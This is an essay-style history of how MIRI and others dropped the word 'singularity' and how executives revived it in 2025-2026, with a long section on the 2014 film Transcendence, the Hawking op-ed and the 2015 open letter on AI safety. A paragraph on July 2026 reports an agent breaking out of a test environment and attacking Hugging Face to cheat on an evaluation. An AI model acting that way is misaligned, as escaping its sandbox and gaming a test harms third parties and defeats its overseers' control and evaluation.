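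Joshua Fox liked the name but thought it might be too broad, since it would fit any AI research group. A stranger could easily think MIRI was trying to build an intelligent machine as fast as possible. That had been the Institute's aim in 2000, but it now warned against this.

In *The Singularity Wars*, Fox also pointed out that the Institute had escaped "two taboo words at once". The second was "artificial intelligence", which had fallen into disrepute in the early 1990s, when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Fox had worked for a software start-up where nobody used the phrase even inside the company, although one of its founders had a master's degree in AI. This second benefit was brief, because "artificial intelligence" soon became fashionable again. Few people now remember that the phrase was ever embarrassing.

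Most of the LessWrong readers who commented on the new name approved, some without much enthusiasm. One who disliked it admitted that nostalgia might be the reason. Another asked how people would feel if the group had always been MIRI and now wanted to become the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A third had searched for "Miri" and found an episode of *Star Trek* in which a disease has killed a planet's adults and the surviving children refuse to believe they are in danger. MIRI's staff said they hadn't known the plot.

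### What AI researchers thought in 2009

The Institute needed the respect of AI researchers, and a panel of leading researchers had recently considered the singularity. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up the panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI, the panel was to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the subject. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it, and its members included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz.

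After months of email and telephone discussion, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, writing that the biologists had faced sudden advances and met during a moratorium on part of their research. AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

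The panel divided its work among three groups. One dealt with legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does harm. Another looked at near-term problems, such as privacy and computer viruses that learn. The third, on long-term concerns, reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about that idea, about a "coming singularity" and about any large-scale loss of control. The chairs gave Kurzweil's writings as the best example of the utopian view and traced the catastrophic view to popular novels and films. The group suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were.

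The panel doubted the intelligence explosion, the Institute's preferred idea, as much as it doubted the singularity, so a better name would not have persuaded its members. But the chairs reported general agreement that it would be valuable to research how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a way to distinguish its forms. Horvitz and Selman mentioned no such interest in the term "singularity", which they put in quotation marks.

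The report is the chairs' interim summary and includes no vote, so it shows the balance of opinion in one selected group but not the size of the minority. *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 collection that paired authors with critics, reprinted the report with two responses. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the panel's narrow view reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and wrote that one might still come fairly soon. He named deep machine learning as one of the promising methods, and it later produced the breakthrough. Vernor Vinge agreed with parts of the report and was cheerful about the rest. He expected more and more people to work on the singularity, "mostly for happy reasons".

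### Contract, vagueness or reputation

The Institute changed its name when it did because of the contract, whose stated purpose was to stop people confusing the Institute with Singularity University. LessWrong readers disagreed about how common the confusion was. One had seen it online only once, in a British newspaper. Another replied that it had come up in almost every conversation with someone who didn't know both groups well, including almost every journalist. A third had told a contact that Singularity University had bought the Summit from the Institute, and then received a sales pitch that congratulated the wrong organization on the purchase.

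The contract can't explain the wider move away from the word. Its announced terms did not mention books, yet Luke Muehlhauser also renamed his, to *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, in 2013. Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a biography from his time at the Singularity Institute, lists the book as "Facing The Singularity". The contract also did not bind Nick Bostrom at Oxford, who gave up the word in his next book.

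The June 2012 post suggests that staff had doubts about the name before they sold it, but the timing weakens this evidence. Singularity University had already made its first approach, so some staff may have known that the name could be part of a deal.

People had complained much earlier that the word was vague. *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, a blog post that drew comments from September 2004, argued that the term was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. Yudkowsky jokingly suggested "International Talk Like a Pirate Day", then noted that it was already taken. In 2006 another reader advised the critics to hurry because the existing term was already well established.

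The word's meaning then became vaguer. Muehlhauser said in the press release about the sale that it "has broadened" since 2000. Fox wrote that it was "time to stop using the word". He thought Singularity University mostly taught about the next generation of technology, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay", and that perhaps this was now what the word meant.

But vagueness alone is a poor explanation, since an author can define a vague word. David Chalmers did so in his 2010 article, making clear which singularity he meant. The Institute also kept "Singularity" in its name for more than five years after Yudkowsky set out the word's three meanings in 2007.

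Some people stopped reading when they saw the word "singularity", so defining it didn't help, and the Institute's supporters had several stories about such people. The June 2012 post describes a friend in Britain who never used the word when discussing AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". A commenter knew a highly intelligent academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name. Another commenter reported that academics regarded Singularity University as some sort of scam because of its fees, and assumed the Institute was behind it. Even the journalist John Horgan, who followed the subject, mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recalls that their 2008 interview went badly as a result.

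One reader said that distinguishing the singularity's three meanings didn't help, because to someone who already associated the word with Kurzweil's curves, it sounded like "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people obsessed with graphs. Readers brought up immortality less often than the curves, though when one of them mentioned the Institute at work, a colleague thought of a television episode about uploading.

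Other readers were not convinced that the name was the problem:

- One objected that the Institute was considering an expensive and risky change on the basis of "mere anecdote". Another suggested adding a sentence to the summary to say that it was not about Kurzweil's ideas.
- One doubted that the academic would have been persuaded by a longer look, because many of the Institute's other premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity.
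- One pointed out that the name attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, and thought Louie Helm had found the Institute that way. Yudkowsky had made the same argument for sharing the word in 2002.
- The same reader proposed leaving the name with the Summit and moving the AI work to a new organization. Others liked this but noted that the Summit brought in much of the money. The sale produced roughly this result, and the Institute got paid for it.

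These objections are fair, and nobody ran an experiment to answer them, such as sending researchers the same summary under two names. Still, everyone who gave up the word by choice and explained why mentioned its connotations. On his personal website, Yudkowsky writes that "singularity" had a much narrower meaning when he helped found the Institute, that it has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that his own work has little to do with Moore's law. "So forget the word," he concludes. Bostrom also cited both the broader meaning and the connotations. Both problems arose largely because the word had broadened mainly towards Kurzweil's meaning and become associated with his predictions.

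### The words that replaced it

Several terms replaced "singularity". Each names one part of what people had meant by the word, so a speaker can use that term without accepting the other parts.

| Term | Who adopted it | What a speaker can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | MIRI, in its texts from 2013 | The date, and whether technology in general is speeding up |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom's 2014 book, then AI companies and their critics | How such a machine comes about, and how quickly |
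| Existential risk | Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge | Whether AI is the greatest danger |
| AI safety | Researchers, companies and governments | Whether machines will ever surpass people |

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating "singularity" as the common name for a general speed-up in technology or the economy, which is a different claim from Good's intelligence explosion. He had spent years trying to reclaim the word for Good's idea, but had now stopped contesting Kurzweil's use of it.

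Bostrom, who had spoken at the first Summit in 2006, gave the fullest explanation in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014). He wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many senses, and that it had gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he thought he would be clearer without the word. He was interested in the possibility of an intelligence explosion and especially in machine superintelligence.

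The same chapter moves away from Kurzweil's reliance on historical trends. It begins with Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The change to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the change to industry made it about 140 times faster again. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days, or about two weeks in Bostrom's version. Bostrom told readers that he did not place much weight on this series, and that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not need "curve-fitting exercises".

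He then quoted Good's famous passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, which Kurzweil and Time had left out, and went straight on to discuss existential risk.

Academics were already using the term "existential risk". Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, which had never had "singularity" in its name. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began at Cambridge in mid-2012 and got a lot of press that autumn and winter, though Muehlhauser noted in a comment under Fox's essay that it still had no funding in early 2013. The term grouped AI with nuclear war and engineered diseases, which respectable people already worried about. A LessWrong reader had recommended a name of this kind to the Singularity Institute for that reason. The reader thought a group that seemed to have compared many dangers before choosing AI would be more convincing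 than one that seemed to have started with AI, and asked people to imagine GiveWell under the name "GiveToMalariaCauses".

"AI safety" spread furthest, probably because it commits a speaker to so little. The term also covers self-driving cars, and an engineer can work on AI safety without any opinion about superintelligence. A government can hold a summit on it, as Britain did at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, but in 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" to show that the focus was on crime and national security, and to avoid associations that "safety" had acquired.

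Specialists also needed words for disagreements that the term "singularity" had obscured. These words include "hard" (sudden) and "soft" (gradual) takeoff, which are listed by the educational website AISafety.info. Kurzweil had discussed the distinction at the first Summit. It is useful because how quickly AI advances is a separate question from whether it improves itself. The researcher Paul Christiano, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, in which progress is continuous and eventually becomes extremely fast. Yudkowsky expects sudden change, but now thinks ordinary improvements by people might cause it before machines start to redesign themselves.

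According to the same website, people have used these newer terms with overlapping and changing meanings, so the original problem has partly returned. The website describes "singularity" as "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community", the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is an informed judgement rather than a count, and counts of the word in books would be hard to interpret because they include the singularities of mathematics and black holes.

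### Did anything change except the label?

The best evidence that little had changed came from MIRI, which told supporters in January 2013 that its mission "remains the same". That mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. A LessWrong reader observed that the old name sounded futuristic and the new one technical, but that the same people were doing the same things.

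Some journalists saw through the new vocabulary or ignored it. Pacific Standard ran a review of Bostrom's book under the headline *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. The reviewer compared Bostrom's careful ordering of scenarios to Christian disputes over whether the Rapture comes before or after the Great Tribulation. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, traced the book to ideas he had met two decades earlier, when he joined the transhumanists, a movement that expected accelerating technology to end in the singularity. A critic in Current Affairs argued in 2020 that Kurzweil had popularized these speculations and Bostrom had made them respectable. David Thorstad still called his target "the singularity hypothesis" when he criticized Bostrom and Chalmers in 2024.

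The central claim, Good's feedback loop, is the same in *Superintelligence* as it was in 1965, so anyone who had rejected it under the old name had no new reason to accept it under the new one. But Bostrom's readers did not also have to consider Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity, his predictions about nanobots or his hope of recreating his dead father. Critics such as Horgan had mostly attacked those ideas, and their criticism no longer applied to the people worried about AI.

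The Institute's work also changed. By early 2013 it had passed its rationality training to a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, and its conference to Singularity University. Its remaining work was mostly mathematics. Yudkowsky describes his research programme as a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. In his example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people and he doesn't want that. In the same way, a machine able to rewrite itself would tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the first such machine could decide the future. Turning this argument into a theorem requires logicians, and a conference audience can't help much with it.

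The Institute's aims had changed years before its name did. It had emphasized safety in its tax returns since 2007, and on his website Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete. The new name probably made more difference to the audience, since researchers had told MIRI that a partisan name would put them off. The AI researchers who signed a 2015 open letter on safe and beneficial AI did not have to endorse a singularity.

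### The word's return in 2025 and 2026

The heads of AI companies had less reason to avoid a word with utopian associations. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). It opens with the claim that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started.

Altman drew on all three of the old schools. The event horizon is Vinge's image. Altman's remark that AI tools already help to build better AI, "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", is a modest form of Good's argument. He also wrote that progress is "one smooth curve" that only looks vertical to people facing forward, and that people and machines will merge slowly, which is close to Kurzweil's view. These ideas conflict much as they did in 2007, when Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste". If we were past an event horizon in Vinge's sense,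 Altman could not say that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Outside the title, Altman used "singularity" only twice and "superintelligence" five times, and he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company".

Other executives followed. Early in 2026 Elon Musk declared that "we have entered the Singularity". Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site, pointed to his missed forecasts, including one that human-level AI would arrive by 2025, and suspected that he wanted to link Tesla, whose sales were falling, to the excitement about AI. In May, Demis Hassabis ended Google's annual developer conference with the line about the "foothills of the singularity" that he used again at Stanford in June. He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth" beforehand. He interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in", which is hard to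 square with being only in the foothills.

In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) linked the attack to Altman's remark. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who answered that the agent had been pursuing a task set by people and that OpenAI could still shut it down. The incident was serious evidence about whether companies can control their systems, but it provided little evidence about an intelligence explosion, which depends on machines designing better machines.

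The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had urged society to plan for smarter machines after the 2009 Summit, complained that none of these executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through four possible definitions: technology accelerating beyond human control, people merging with AI, the future becoming impossible to foresee, and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He argued that none of these had happened. His judgement of AI's abilities may date quickly, but his complaint about definitions doesn't depend on it. The definition matters because an executive who means "the era that we're in" can't be wrong, whereas others can check a claim about Good's machine.

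By November 2026 the word was back in Fortune's headlines. The subtitle of Kahn's feature *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) described the singularity as a turning point "when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up". A companion piece, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), collected views on moral machines, brain implants and consciousness from six people, including Altman, Kurzweil and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. None of the six used the word "singularity" in the passages Fortune printed. The editors had grouped these topics under it, much as magazines did in 2011.

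Groups that want to slow AI down have kept to "superintelligence", and governments that discuss limits on AI mostly use it too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a grim forecast the year before, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The word is also practical, because somebody has to build a superintelligence, and a treaty can try to forbid that or set conditions on it. Lawmakers would struggle to postpone a singularity described as an era that has already begun.

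## How a film and an op-ed carried the warning in 2014

In April 2014, little more than a year after the Singularity Institute became MIRI, Warner Bros. released *Transcendence*, a thriller about the singularity starring Johnny Depp. Critics disliked it and it lost money, but Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote an article that used its release to warn the public about superintelligent machines. By the following January, dozens of AI researchers had signed a letter calling for work on making AI safe. Much of what led to the letter had started before the film and the article.

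### *Transcendence*

Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher who expects a conscious computer to bring about the singularity, which he calls "transcendence". A member of an anti-technology terrorist group shoots him with a bullet laced with polonium, leaving him at most a month to live. His wife Evelyn, also a scientist, uploads his mind to their experimental computer. Their friend Max thinks the upload is only an imitation and wants to shut it down, but Evelyn connects it to the internet. Within two years the upload has taken over a desert town, where its microscopic machines heal the sick and start to clean up pollution. It can also control the minds of people it has treated. Evelyn and the FBI end up working with the group, and the uploaded Will lets them destroy him with a computer virus that also shuts down technology around the world.

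MIRI mainly feared a machine whose designers had given it the wrong goal, whereas Will, Depp's character, starts out as a man who loves his wife. The people in the film are also luckier than MIRI expected real people to be. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, pointed out that they win only because Will accepts the virus, and that people may never get the chance to stop a real AI.

Baum, who studies global catastrophes, was not sure they should have stopped Will. He thought it was a mistake if the loss of electronics was permanent, because people could then never settle in space, and Will seemed to be improving the world. If the loss was temporary, he thought they were right, because they had gained time to think before anyone launched another AI. But Baum's list of what Will did for people leaves out the mind control, which most viewers would probably count against Will.

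The director, Wally Pfister, took unusual care with the science. Before filming, he flew two Berkeley scientists to Los Angeles, the neuroscientist Jose Carmena and the nanotechnology specialist Michel Maharbiz. They spent ten hours going through the script line by line, according to Zeitchik's *Transcendence raises concerns of the digital age*.

Neither adviser defended the results as realistic when he spoke to Sloan Science and Film about *Transcendence*. Carmena didn't know whether anyone could upload even a monkey's brain. Maharbiz said the film's nanotechnology broke "tons of laws of thermodynamics". He was amused that a vast mind escaped over a satellite link in 32 seconds, less time than he needed to download a YouTube clip. Asked whether the singularity would be good or bad, Carmena said not enough was known, so he didn't worry about it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the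 same university, did worry about it.

*Transcendence* cost between $100 million and $150 million to make and took $103 million in cinemas, including $23 million in North America. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so the film lost a lot of money. Only 19% of the 228 reviews collected by the website Rotten Tomatoes were positive, and most of the complaints were about the plot. Even so, ticket sales at about $8 each suggest that nearly 3 million people in North America saw it in a cinema, about 400 times the total attendance at the seven Singularity Summits.

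MIRI had planned to do less direct outreach in 2014, but it made an exception for *Transcendence*, which it called "a unique opportunity to direct many eyeballs to our writings". Gizmodo had already interviewed MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, and asked him about Spike Jonze's *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system. He also said in the interview that when he first looked into the problem of superintelligence, fewer than five people in the world were working on it full time. *Transcendence* was riskier for MIRI than *Her*, because its characters most worried about AI are terrorists who murder researchers.

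### The op-ed

Four people who did not work for MIRI wrote the response that newspapers noticed. Their article appeared in the Huffington Post on the film's opening weekend as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), and in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May. Three were physicists: Hawking at Cambridge, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek at MIT. Russell, who had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, was the only computer scientist.

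The article has fewer than 700 words, and its argument has four steps:

1. No physical law stops people from arranging matter so that it computes better than a human brain.
2. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then improve their own design again and again, as I. J. Good realized in 1965.
3. AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, but creating it could also be the last event in human history.
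4. Outside a few nonprofits, hardly anyone is doing serious research on how to avoid the risks.

Physicists can speak with authority about what physical law allows, but this shows only that such machines are possible. The authors gave no reason to think that each improvement would lead to another of similar size, an assumption David Chalmers had identified as the weak point of Good's argument. They also gave no date or probability, but they needed neither because they asked only for more research, and even a small chance of a very large disaster justifies some. Tegmark had argued similarly in an earlier piece for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, saying that even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime called for precautions.

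The op-ed's best-known passage compares the prospect of superhuman AI to a message from a superior alien civilization saying it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here". The comparison makes neglecting AI's risks look absurd, but it assumes that superhuman AI is certain to arrive and that we know roughly when, which sceptics deny. As evidence, the authors listed recent products, including self-driving cars and Apple's assistant Siri, none of which could redesign itself.

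They also left out why a superintelligent machine would harm anyone. Russell had given a reason seven weeks earlier, in a conversation summarized in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Nobody knows how to specify what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it safely. Training the machine with rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to define what to reward. MIRI had been making a similar argument for years, but it would have been hard to fit into a short article about a film.

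The article did not mention Kurzweil, 2045 or immortality. It used the word "singularity" once, in quotation marks, as Vinge's name for what Depp's character calls transcendence. The authors also mentioned autonomous weapons and job losses, which gave readers who thought superintelligence far-fetched other reasons to worry.

The two versions differ very little in substance. In the Huffington Post's, aliens send a "text message", and the final appeal is to everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". The Independent shortened both phrases. Tegmark is listed as second author in the American version, as in the excerpt by Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014), while Russell is second in the British one.

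The headlines changed much more. The American one mentions superintelligent machines but no author. The Independent's begins with Stephen Hawking's name, followed by words in quotation marks that end "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The quoted words are not in the article, and the headline omits the other three authors.

Other outlets followed The Independent. The technology site io9 called its report *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*. In the op-ed, the mistake is dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The headline turned this warning against complacency into a warning against AI itself, and credited it only to Hawking, the best-known author. Electronic Design's headline, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, did mention his coauthors.

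The op-ed in The Independent gave its authors' academic posts but not their connections with the nonprofits they recommended. It listed four groups, including MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, a research centre at Oxford and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to CSER, as Moss (2014) announced on a university website. Tegmark was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute.

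Russell continued to discuss the film for some weeks, including on 9 May with the neuroscientist Christof Koch on American radio, in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014). Vice's *The Pop Singularity of Transcendence* described a public debate between people who shared Kurzweil's hopes and others who urged extreme caution.

### What followed the op-ed

The Future of Life Institute officially launched at MIT on 24 May 2014, and its *Our history* dates its founding to that month. The op-ed can't have led to the founding, because its authors had already named the institute in April. io9's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists the institute's five founders as Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. At the launch, the actor Alan Alda chaired a panel on genetics, the economy and AI. Wilczek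 covered autonomous weapons, and Tallinn covered what Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, called "long-term AI and singularity scenarios".

Elon Musk, who appears briefly in *Transcendence* as himself in a lecture audience, also warned about AI that year. He had been concerned about it since his lunch with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind about two years before. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark repeated in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*.

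On 24 October, Elon Musk told a symposium at MIT that AI might be the "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. He wanted governments to start regulating the technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* connected his fears with his recent reading. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out that summer.

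Hawking's most quoted statement came in reply to a question about the new system he used to speak, which learned from his writing and suggested his next word. In an interview published on 2 December, he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and people, limited by slow evolution, could not compete. This was Good's argument without the op-ed's hopes of ending war and disease. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

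Tegmark recruited both Hawking and Musk as scientific advisers to his institute, and he helped organize the event that made Musk a donor. But the Scientific American column *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* gives him too much credit in saying that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had all been responding to his initiative. The column's own example was Hawking's remark to the BBC, which answered a question about his speech system.

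### Puerto Rico and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the institute held a conference in San Juan called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tallinn helped pay for it. The organizers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. In the group photograph, 79 people are identified, about a tenth as many as attended a late Summit.

Some of the planning resembles advice Russell gave GiveWell in February 2014, before the op-ed appeared and *Transcendence* opened. He wanted about a dozen researchers to spend a week or two on a retreat developing a technical framework for studying the risks. He also suggested that GiveWell consult Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Murray Shanahan and Bostrom. The first three joined Russell and Tegmark on the conference's organizing committee, and Bostrom gave a talk. The conference was larger and shorter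 than the retreat Russell had proposed, and nothing shows that it grew directly out of his proposal.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, the law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. A Sunday evening session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and a panel that included Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shanahan and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Several of these people had appeared at Summits, and in Puerto Rico they were talking to people who built AI systems, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had gone to Google with Geoffrey Hinton.

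The open letter followed on 11 January, with a list of research priorities from the conference. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by the time CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it. They included Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also signed. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not ask for any bans. The press again preferred a warning from famous people, and io9's report on the letter began with Hawking and Musk. Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) listed about 15 outlets that had covered the letter.

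Four days later Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, about twice what MIRI's donors had given in the previous five years. He explained his decision by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as adding that he agreed with them. So the link between the letter and the money is much better documented than any link between the op-ed and the conference. But Musk had also attended the conference, as CSER (2015) noted, and may have been ready to give before the letter appeared.

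Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. Later that year the institute chose 37 projects. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run.

### The sceptics and Russell's answers

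Many AI researchers thought the publicity was a distraction. The best-known objection came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The New Yorker printed a version of the remark without his name, along with one from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, who called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a technology writer who worked at Microsoft, told the magazine that the argument was "really about religion", a comparison Kurzweil's critics had often made.

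Ng's comparison implies that superintelligence is very far away and that nobody can do useful work on such a distant problem yet. Russell answered the first claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that people were not trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

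That year he also replied to researchers who thought superintelligent machines would never arrive. In an article for the New York Times, Russell (2019) compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff at full speed with all of humanity on board and promises that "we'll run out of gas before we get there". The reply is effective against AI researchers because they would be relying on their own field to fail. Russell could not prove that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, but predicting that they will never arrive doesn't dispute the danger.

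Russell had more trouble with the second claim. In February 2014 he had admitted that researchers lacked a technical framework for the subject, so Ng could fairly have asked what they were supposed to do. Russell proposed building the framework first, which he expected to take a few years. He also thought that rapid progress in many parts of AI had made waiting harder to justify than it had been five or ten years earlier. The general-purpose systems of the 2020s are evidence for his view, and Ng's comparison now looks much weaker than it did in 2015.

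### Why researchers listened

Russell had tried to interest his colleagues in the long-term effects of AI in the late 1990s, when he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", but he came away thinking that most of them did not want to discuss the subject. In 2014 he gave GiveWell four reasons for their reluctance, and the events of 2015 helped address each one.

| Obstacle, according to Russell in February 2014 | What happened in 2015 |
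|---|---|
| People associated the risk with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials | Both authors of the standard textbook and the president of the AAAI signed a letter about AI safety |
| Researchers took talk of risk as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology | The letter praised AI's benefits and asked for no ban |
| Work on distant risks took time away from current projects | Musk's gift paid researchers to do it |
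| The field was large and fragmented | The conference produced a shared list of research priorities |

The Summits had done little about most of these obstacles. They had put respected scientists on stage, but usually to talk about their own work, and they offered researchers no grants to apply for. Russell's support also counted for more with computer scientists than Hawking's, because Russell worked on AI. In 2020, *Book review* on the blog Slate Star Codex treated the existence of Russell's *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously.

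The warning had reached new people, most clearly members of the AAAI's 2009 panel, which had been sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and a singularity. The panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman, helped to organize the Puerto Rico conference. Horvitz signed the letter, as did two other members, Dietterich and Margaret Boden. They could sign without changing their minds about an intelligence explosion, because the letter asked for the kind of research on verifying AI systems that the panel had already supported.
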